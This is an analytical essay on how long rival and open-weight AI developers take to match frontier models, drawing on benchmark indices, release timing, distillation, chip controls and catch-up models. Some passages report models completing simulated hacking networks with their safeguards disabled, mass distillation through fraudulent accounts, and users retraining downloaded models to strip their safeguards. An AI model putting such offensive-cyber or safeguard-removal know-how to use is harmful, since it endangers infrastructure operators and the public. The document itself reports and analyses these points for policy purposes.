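For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. In the scores that Epoch AI published that September, Kimi K3 scores 157.33. That is higher than the leading model in February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22), but lower than GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55), which OpenAI released on March 5. The American frontier therefore passed Kimi K3's level on March 5, and China's lag on July 16 was 133 days, or 4.4 months.

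The day before Kimi K3's release, the lag was 216 days. The best Chinese model until then was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.55, a level American models had first passed on December 11, 2025. Kimi K3 cut the lag by 83 days, and it then began growing again by a day every day. Because the lag is much smaller right after a big Chinese release than right before one, Epoch averages it over many days.

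### The measured lags

The table lists Epoch's results. The last row applies its rule for Chinese models to the September 2026 scores.

| Followers | Period | Average lag | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | No statistically significant difference |
| Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Within 1 point |
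| Open-weight models | January 1 to May 28, 2026 | 4 months | No statistically significant difference |
| Open-weight models | January 1 to May 28, 2026 | 6 months | A higher score |
| Chinese models | January 1 to August 13, 2026 | 6 months (range 4 to 8) | Within 1 point |

The first and third rows are weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind in 2026. Epoch AI gives the October 2025 estimate a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which easily includes the later estimate of four months. The two studies also averaged differently. The first averaged the lag over levels of capability, while the second averaged it over days. A level that open-weight models haven't reached yet is left out of the first average but raises the second every day.

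The measured lag depends on what counts as a match. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, recalculate the index many times on randomly resampled test results. They count an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can still pass. When they require the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grows from four months to six.

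The six-month figure also agrees better with the gap in points. Edwards and Emberson put that gap at 8 points on average, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The frontier has been rising by 14 or 15 points a year, so an 8-point rise takes six to seven months. A four-month lag would give a gap of only about 5 points.

The choice of rule probably also explains much of why the measured lag is three or four months for open-weight models but seven for Chinese ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two groups overlap heavily. They overlapped less in 2024, when Meta, an American company, made some of the strongest open-weight models. For a few weeks that summer, its Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, so the open-weight lag was zero.

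### Other ways to time a catch-up

Some analysts prefer to time individual catch-ups. The research firm SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of AI agents. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

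Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the figure for the last era depends on a judgment call. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the same benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues start the era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is still faster than 8.5 months but not twice as fast.

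For the first reasoning models, too, the time rivals took to catch up depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* records when the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossed each score threshold on individual benchmarks. By this method, the Chinese company DeepSeek closed the gap in 4.3 months, because its R1 model of January 2025 crossed several of the thresholds that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed in September 2024. Cloutier and colleagues, using their own mix of benchmarks, count the gap as closed only when DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. On the ECI, R1 had beaten o1-preview by January, but no open-weight model beat the full version of o1, released in December 2024, until July 2025.

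So the same catch-up took 4.3, 7 or 8.5 months, depending on the tests and on which version of o1 one starts from.

Timing by thresholds has another weakness. *How far behind are open models?* leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has crossed yet. If those turn out to be the ones that take longest to reach, the average lag is too short for recent years, as it may be in Agarwal and Gort's study.

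### How long a model stays on top

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023 and led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. In July 2026 Epoch AI counted 17 later leaders, whose leads lasted a median of about seven weeks. The longest, o1's, lasted 98 days.

Rivals don't necessarily catch up in seven weeks now, because a model also loses the lead when its own developer releases a better one. By the September 2026 scores, 8 of the 17 changes at the top since GPT-4 were one OpenAI model replacing another. OpenAI led continuously for 180 days, from December 11, 2025 to June 9, 2026, with four models, none of which led for more than 56 days. Samsung kept its lead in memory chips in much the same way.

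Some of these changes are also too small to mean much. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if it beats the top score by any amount, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 with a lead of 0.29 points. Epoch also recalculates all the scores as new test results come in, which can reverse a close ranking. In the July scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.29 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so OpenAI's run as leader hadn't ended. By September, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.77 points behind.

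The table shows separately how long a model ranked first and how long rivals took to match it. A model counts as matched when another developer's model scores at least as high in the September 2026 data.

| Model | Released | Days on top | Days to first rival | Days to third rival | Days to fifth rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 | 352 (Anthropic) | 497 (Meta) | 555 (Alibaba) |
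| o1 | December 2024 | 104 | 104 (Google DeepMind) | 204 (xAI) | 286 (DeepSeek) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 103 (Google DeepMind) | 194 (xAI) | 244 (Meta) |

(Epoch's July analysis gives o1 98 days because it dates Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier.)

A rival took the lead from both GPT-4 and o1, so their time in the lead equals the time the first rival took to match them. GPT-5 lost the lead to GPT-5 Pro after 61 days, but no rival matched it for another six weeks. The fifth rival took eight months.

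The first rival arrived much sooner for o1 than for GPT-4, but hardly any sooner for GPT-5. The wait for the fifth rival fell from 18 months for GPT-4 to nine for o1 and eight for GPT-5. These are only three models, and a tiny difference in score can change the date of a match. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 and scores 149.97, which is 0.03 points too low to count, so Anthropic only matched GPT-5 with its next model, 182 days after GPT-5 came out.

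The wait that matters depends on the purpose. A customer who wants a second supplier needs only one rival to match the model. A company's rules on using a capability weaken once a developer without the same rules has a matching model, and that developer could be the first rival or the fifth. An open-weight match matters most for those rules, because its developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

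### When the frontier speeds up

A lag in months measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current capability. The gap in capability also depends on how fast the leaders have improved since then.

The leaders have sped up. Epoch AI finds that the top score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. A follower that stayed exactly four months behind would have trailed by a little under 3 points at the old pace and a little over 5 at the new one. Measured in months it would have held its position, while in capability it would have fallen further behind. (The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Epoch's 90% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old pace.)

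When the top score barely changes, a tiny difference in scores can add many months to the measured lag. In the year after GPT-4, the top score rose by only about 0.3 points, with Claude 3 Opus. China's longest lag, 14 months, is the time from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, which Epoch counted as a match because the two were less than a point apart. In the September 2026 scores they are 1.6 points apart, so DeepSeek-V2 no longer qualifies, and the first Chinese match is an Alibaba model released a month after DeepSeek-V2. If a match has to score higher than GPT-4, the first Chinese one came in September 2024, after 18 months.

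An error of one point in a follower's score shifts the date of the match by weeks when leading models improve in big, frequent steps, but by months when they improve slowly. The long lags of 2023 and 2024 are therefore less precise than they look, and part of the decline in lags since then is due to leading models improving faster.

### Where benchmark scores mislead

Public benchmarks tend to make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train their models on problems that closely resemble the test. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models trail closed models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. They think this is probably because open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. If so, the true lag is longer than four or six months.

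Developers also choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot released with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On the ECI, Kimi K3 is about level with Opus 4.8 and nearly 4 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of about three months of progress at the frontier.

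Even carefully chosen benchmarks can miss what users care about. Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own set of tests, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

Benchmarks can also hide the leader's advantage when scores approach the maximum. If the leader scores 98% on a test and the follower 95%, the leader can gain at most two more points however much it improves, so the follower can narrow the gap in scores without getting near the leader's actual ability. An index can correct for this only by adding harder tests. Epoch keeps doing so, and in early July 2026 it added seven more benchmarks to the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

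Missing test results make the lag look too long. Epoch can't score a model until enough people have tested it, and open-weight models often have fewer results. When Epoch published its October 2025 estimate, it had too few results to score several recent open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and it warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was.

### Models that exist before their release

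The matching lag runs from one release to another, but a developer can have a model for months before the public can use it. If both the leader and the follower wait equally long, the delays cancel out. In general,

measured lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

where the true lag runs from the day the leader has the capability to the day the follower has it.

Suppose a leading company finishes a model in January and releases it in July. A rival finishes an equally good model in September and releases it in October. The lag measured from release dates is three months, even though the rival finished its model eight months after the leader.

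Leading developers have waited months to release some finished models. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. For Claude Fable 5 they estimate 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished the underlying model, Claude Mythos, in mid-February 2026. Selected companies used a preview of Mythos to find software flaws before Anthropic released the model publicly, so the public release date doesn't show when the capability was first in use.

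Cloutier and colleagues argue that long delays before release are nothing new, in reply to people who suspect that catch-up times have shortened only because the leading companies now spend longer on safety testing. Their argument is even stronger than they make it if their two examples are typical, because the leader's delay would then have fallen from 218 days to 114. That would lengthen the measured lag by about three and a half months, so the true lag would have fallen by more than the release dates suggest.

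That may have changed by late 2026. Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic both held models far more powerful than anything they had released. If leaders hold back more, the measured lag shrinks even when followers get no faster. If leaders stopped releasing new models altogether, followers would reach the best public score and the measured lag would fall to zero, but outsiders could not tell how far ahead the leaders were.

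Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on July 16, 2026, but had not yet published its weights when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was preparing to examine it. The 133-day lag in the earlier example is therefore correct as the time to a Chinese match but understates the time to an open-weight one.

### A simulated break-in as a check

An average over 50 benchmarks is a poor guide to any particular capability. Computer hacking is a useful one to check because a model that is good at it could do real damage, and because the UK AI Security Institute has tested both closed and open-weight models on it.

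The institute's results for 70 narrow hacking tasks are close to Epoch's. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, most closely matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months before it. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind the frontier when it came out, so it seems to have been relatively good at hacking. Part of the difference may come from the methods, since the institute looks for the most similar earlier model and Epoch looks for the last date when no model was better.

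The lag was somewhat longer on simulated computer networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. A longer lag would be expected on long tasks, because small differences in reliability compound with each step. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step attack in 36% of attempts, compared with 12% for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time.

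In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated company networks, a small and weakly defended one. On December 1, the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten its hardest network in every completed run. The models had some help, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, a second developer had almost certainly passed the April result in less than eight months. It may have done so much sooner, since December 1 is only the date the institute reported the harder test.

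Only a rough estimate is available for open-weight models. A lag of four to seven months after April 2026 would put their first success between August and November, and the longer lag on simulated networks would push it later. Using the four-month average to forecast a task like this would underestimate how long followers take.

### The matching lag and the entry interval

Both the matching lag and the entry interval measure how long a leader goes without competition, but they differ in nearly every detail.

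| | Entry interval | Matching lag |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | The first sale of a new kind of product | The release of a more capable model |
| Who counts as a rival | Any firm that begins to make and sell the product | Another developer or group of developers, usually with models already on sale |
| Ends when | Competitors begin to enter in large numbers | One rival model reaches the same score |
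| Quality of the rival's product | Makes no difference | Decides whether there is a match |
| How often it occurs | Once per market | With every advance at the frontier |

Most of these differences shorten the matching lag, because the rivals already make AI models and the lag ends with the first match. The quality requirement lengthens it, because a poor copy doesn't count as a match.

If models at least as capable as GPT-4 are treated as a new product, counting the developers that offer one gives the closest AI equivalent of an entry interval. According to the September 2026 scores, OpenAI was the only developer with such a model throughout 2023. Anthropic joined it in February 2024, Google DeepMind in May, Meta and Mistral in July, Alibaba in September, and Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek in December. A yearly directory like the *Thomas Register* would list one maker in 2023 and nine in 2024,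 which gives an entry interval of one year.

The one-year lag in matching GPT-4 is less than a third of the 3.4 years Agarwal and Gort found for products of 1967 to 1986. It is also about three times the four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026, although part of that difference comes from comparing different years. But the one-year figure depends on treating GPT-4 as the start of a new market. OpenAI and others were already selling weaker language models when GPT-4 came out, and a trade directory would probably have listed it under the same heading as those models.

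## How AI capabilities pass between developers and what slows them

Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the historical fall in entry times to know-how moving more easily between firms, and part of it to growing markets. Both causes apply to AI. Some know-how moves between developers through publications and people, as it did between dye makers or carmakers. A rival can also download a competitor's model or train on its answers. The AI market has also grown enormously, although it has attracted so much spending that most firms can't afford to compete at the frontier.

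### Papers, announcements and people

Leading developers publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, concluded that better training methods had come to spread mainly through employees switching companies. But followers still publish, and if one of them works out a leader's method and describes it in a paper, the leader's secrecy no longer holds back the others.

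Even a secretive developer can't hide that its product works, and that knowledge alone can save rivals a lot of time. Suppose a lab has five equally promising ideas, each takes six months to test, and exactly one works. Finding it by testing them one after another takes 18 months on average. A rival that learns from an announcement which idea worked needs only six. Real announcements are vaguer, but they still help research managers decide where to put their staff.

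Staff move among AI developers much as they did in the early car industry, when former employees of Michigan carmakers set up competing firms. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which became the first rival to match GPT-4. Both companies are in California, which doesn't enforce non-compete agreements.

Researchers' moves between countries favor the leaders. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), describes many Chinese researchers moving to American labs for higher pay, more computing power and talented colleagues. Hiring may therefore explain much of how American developers match each other, but much less of how Chinese developers match them.

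### Downloaded models and borrowed answers

When a developer releases a model's weights, others get the capability as soon as they download the file, though not necessarily the know-how. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that such releases often leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and retrain the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Still, a follower that starts from a finished model avoids much of the cost of training one.

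Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and license terms are hard to enforce. Once one developer has released a model with a given capability, the number of others that could have built one matters much less.

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is the nearest thing in AI to reverse-engineering a competitor's product. Developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Some also use it on other companies' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

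Those numbers show a large effort to copy, but they don't measure how much the copying improved the followers' models. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, because it competes with these companies and has urged policymakers to disrupt distillation and tighten controls on chips for Chinese labs.

Distillation should be more useful for narrowing a competitor's lead than for taking the lead. A follower needs access to a stronger model, so it can't start distilling until the leader lets outsiders use one, and it has less to gain as the gap closes.

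### A bigger market and a more expensive frontier

The growth in AI spending has few precedents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP, and puts the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion.

A growing market attracts competitors, but it can also raise the amount each must spend to compete. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, according to Pilz and colleagues, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone.

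The number of capable firms, one possible cause of the historical decline, therefore depends on how advanced the capability is. At least nine developers had a model as good as GPT-4 by the end of 2024. Far fewer can pay for the next frontier model. Epoch AI's first estimates of how much computing power the top frontier developers use, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, covered five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. All five are American or belong to American companies.

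### From o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days later.

Some of the groundwork was public before either date. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning. According to Cloutier and colleagues, by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models do more computation before they answer. In February 2024, DeepSeek described the learning algorithm it later used for R1.

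When OpenAI released o1-preview, it published charts showing that accuracy rose with more thinking time and more reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for success. It also published a handful of complete reasoning transcripts. But it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and did not release the weights or the training recipe.

DeepSeek reports in its R1 paper that it started with its own base model, V3, and trained it on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming tasks. A program rewarded correct final answers, and the model had no worked solutions to imitate. This reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, from 15.6% to 71%. The model's reasoning was hard to read, so for R1 itself DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few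 thousand readable examples, then used more reinforcement learning and a large set of selected answers.

DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps, a method suggested by one of the clearest public hints, but dropped it, reporting that it did not work well. The success of o1-preview may have helped more by showing that the general direction was worth a large effort.

The main dispute is over how much DeepSeek took from OpenAI's models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. In 2025 DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3 had learned from web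 pages, some of which contain AI-written text. Outsiders still can't tell how much of R1's ability came from OpenAI's outputs.

DeepSeek had probably been working on reasoning before o1-preview came out, so the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 probably don't measure how long copying took. DeepSeek put an early version, R1-Lite-Preview, online on November 20, 2024, just 69 days after o1-preview, and a lab could hardly have built that from nothing in so little time. The next follower had an easier job because it could read DeepSeek's paper and download R1.

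### Chips and the rules on selling them

Computing power is the most obvious thing that followers lack. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment, worked out how much power it could support, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips the buildings held. They estimated that the data center held about 113,000 Huawei chips, with computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000). The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

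In August 2024 the largest AI data center in the world had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Horinger therefore has about as much computing power as the largest data center had two years earlier, while Chinese models trail American ones by only about six months.

One reason is that Chinese developers also use chips outside China. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site, cites a *South China Morning Post* report that China can remotely access the equivalent of about 1 million H100s through foreign cloud services in 2026, and that this will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times Horinger's capacity.

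American export controls limit the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects one bottleneck, memory, to ease by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it got from China in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

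The controls work only while they remain in force. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it computing power that it could not produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

National totals of computing power also exaggerate an individual lab's disadvantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about 9 times as much computing power as China, but that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American lab would do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5, because researchers can't split all their work into parallel tasks.

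### Secret methods and unreleased models

Leaders can slow followers by keeping methods secret or limiting who may use a model. When OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, rivals could still see that the approach worked and buy access to the answers, but they couldn't directly imitate the steps. Letting only selected companies use a model, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos, also makes distillation harder. A leader that tells nobody about a model avoids revealing that its approach works.

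A developer that keeps a model unreleased denies rivals something to copy, and it can also use the model to write code, run experiments and design the next model. Followers would then be competing against researchers with a better tool, a possibility Pilz and colleagues raised in 2023. If such a model made the leader's research 20% faster, the leader would do in a year what used to take more than 14 months, and a follower without a similar tool would fall more than two months further behind each year.

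However, followers also get better tools, because they can use the best commercial and open-weight models. A leader gains an advantage only to the extent that its internal model is better than those. That gap may have grown recently, if Axios was right about the models OpenAI and Anthropic are holding back.

### Why cheaper computing helps leaders too

It is tempting to think that falling costs must eventually let everyone catch up. Pilz and colleagues explain why they need not. They describe a model's performance as

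*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money spent on computing, *f*ₕ gives the number of operations that the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance that those operations produce. Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ.

Machine learning chips have doubled their operations per dollar about every two years. For image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Together, these rates halve the cost of reaching a given accuracy about every six and a half months, or reduce it 160-fold in four years. The cost of training one kind of image classifier to 93% accuracy fell at least 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

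This lets more developers afford any given level of capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also gives every developer more capability for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The performance effect applies to leaders as much as to anyone else, so by the time a small developer can afford a capability that only the leader had before, the leader has a better one.

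Epoch AI's data from late 2025 contain examples of both. The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index as it stood then, and the estimate of GPT-5's computation is speculative.

| Model | Released | Training computation (GPT-4 = 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.19 | 139.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.1 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 0.20 | 145.1 |

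DeepSeek far exceeded GPT-4's level with a fifth of the computation. Ten months later, Moonshot used about the same amount as DeepSeek for Kimi K2 Thinking and scored almost 6 points higher. OpenAI, with about 16 times as much computation as Moonshot, was already 5 points beyond that. (Some of the savings may come from distillation, if followers got part of their training from models that others had paid for. Nor does spending guarantee a lead. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used nearly 90 times as much computation for Grok 3 as DeepSeek did for R1, and Grok 3 scored slightly lower.)

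If budgets stay constant and every developer has equally good methods, the argument gives a simple formula for how far behind a follower will be:

lag = 6.5 months × log₂(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget)

In this model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget stays almost 22 months behind. Each further doubling of the ratio between their budgets adds six and a half months. The gap grows if leaders raise their spending faster than followers do, or if they keep better algorithms to themselves. Pilz and colleagues thought both were happening.

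With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1, the formula gives a lag of about 12 months, roughly twice the measured lag of Chinese models. One reason for the difference may be that the formula leaves out everything a follower learns from the leader. Another may be that training costs have fallen faster for language models than they did for image classifiers.

Followers can catch up completely if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that more spending could not produce a meaningful lead. But in contests where only relative performance counts, such as automated trading, even a tiny lead can remain valuable.

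### How much of catching up is learning from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates what a follower learns from the leader from what it works out by itself. The paper, published in November, is about agreements to pause AI development, so it asks how soon a follower would catch a leader that had stopped. In each month, the follower's capability grows by

own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

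The second part is diffusion, which closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. Diffusion contributes less as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn from the leader.

Gan takes two numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. If the follower had relied entirely on its own research at a steady pace, it would need only six months. The extra six months imply that most of its earlier progress came from a leader that was still advancing.

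With constant research speeds, the catch-up time divided by the lag is

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

where *u* is the initial amount of diffusion divided by the amount of own research. For the ratio to be 2, *u* must be about 3.9, so diffusion accounts for 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress at the start. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, the figure is 81% and diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

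The constant-speed version shows why the last part takes so long. This table measures the gap as the number of months the follower would need to close it at its initial pace.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap remaining | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in six months and the rest in the next six. Without diffusion, it would need almost 30 months to close the gap.

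The 81% is calculated from an assumption about how long catching up would take, and Gan makes clear that it is not a measurement. The assumption is untested because no leader has ever stopped advancing. The figure is also sensitive to the starting lag. If the catch-up time is still 12 months, a lag of four months implies 94% diffusion and a lag of eight months implies 58%.

The 81% figure may also be too high for Chinese developers. The numbers imply that, at the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower that slow would have nearly 60 times less computing power for research than the leader. Parrack estimates 3.5 times less, which would put the follower's research at about 53% of the leader's pace. Either something other than computing power holds the follower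 back, or it would catch up in less than 12 months and owes less to diffusion. Gan finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

The catch-up time also shrinks during an agreed pause that both sides observe. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even while nobody uses it to improve AI. A follower that broke the agreement after one year would need 8.6 months to reach the level where the leader stopped, and one that broke it after two years would need 5.7 months.

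### Whether lags will stay short

Gan's equations also help answer the longer-running question of whether leaders will pull away. If both sides work at constant speeds, and the follower's own research runs at a fraction *r* of the leader's speed, the lag settles at (1 − *r*) ÷ *δ* months.

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's pace | Lag if diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap a month | Lag if it closes 5.3% |
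|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 months | 18.8 months |
| 13% | 8.2 months | 16.3 months |
| 53% | 4.5 months | 8.9 months |

(These are illustrations. Gan fitted the 10.6% and the 13% to a version in which research accelerates, so the middle row doesn't reproduce the six-month starting lag.)

Lags should be short if capabilities spread easily between developers. If diffusion stays as strong as Gan supposes, even a follower that does no research of its own never falls more than nine and a half months behind. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead and the others identify what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. They argue that no method stays secret forever and that the catch-up time has halved with each of three eras. A leader that blocks one route leaves others open. If it stops publishing, rivals can hire its staff, and if it bans their accounts, they can still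 see what its products do. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite years of export controls and much less computing power.

Those who expect the lag to grow can accept this history and still think that the conditions behind it are ending. Until now, leaders have sold their best models to almost anyone. If they keep their strongest models for their own research, rivals will have less to distill and may not know what to aim for. As AI does more of the research, a leader with more computing power will also have, in effect, more researchers. A leader working at 1.9 times the follower's speed would, with no diffusion, add almost 11 months of the follower's work to its lead every year.

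In the table, diffusion appears to matter more than the follower's own research. Cutting that research from 53% of the leader's pace to zero adds about five months to the lag. Halving diffusion as well adds more than nine months. The two may not be separate in practice, though, because a follower may learn about a method but lack the chips to use it.

Parrack, who stresses America's computing advantage, also warns that China could eliminate much or all of the American lead overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying algorithms. In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, democracies hold a commanding lead if governments tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation, and China is close to the frontier if they don't.

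The evidence so far suggests that other AI developers lag the leaders by months. It comes from a period when the leaders released most of what they built, so it would be a poor guide if they stopped doing so.

### Time to prepare

If a leading model can help someone break into a power grid, models anyone can download will probably be able to do the same before long. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). During the buffer, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

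Toner argued against a policy of keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely. Restricting the largest computing clusters can affect who reaches the frontier, but any given capability keeps getting cheaper. A laptop with a high-end gaming chip can often do what required a world-class cluster only a couple of years earlier. A government that tried to stop this would have to police ever smaller amounts of computing, with more intrusion and less success. Nuclear weapons are easier to control because they require enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* points out, but controlling them has still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

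Toner would use the time to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, to build the best models' hacking skills into defensive software, to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to stockpile protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case, arguing that controlling AI's spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

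A four-month lag before open-weight models catch up leaves very little time to prepare. A hypothetical power company that needs 18 months to replace its control software would be exposed for more than a year. But this buffer can start before any model has the capability if developers or governments see it coming. A clear warning a year ahead would extend the buffer from four months to 16. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices create known pathogens. Delaying wide availability would also lengthen the buffer, and Toner supports modest delays.

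Toner doesn't promise that this would be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, she thinks our chances are poor. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

A reader of Toner's newsletter asked why, if coordination is possible, the world shouldn't slow the frontier itself. Technology may improve exponentially, the reader wrote, but people's ability to adapt doesn't have to. Gan's model gives this argument some support. In the constant-speed version, a follower six months behind reaches the leader's current level in six months if the leader keeps moving and in 12 if the leader stops. A pause by the leader alone would therefore double the buffer for its newest capabilities.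 But after those 12 months, the leader would no longer have a stronger model to defend against the follower's.
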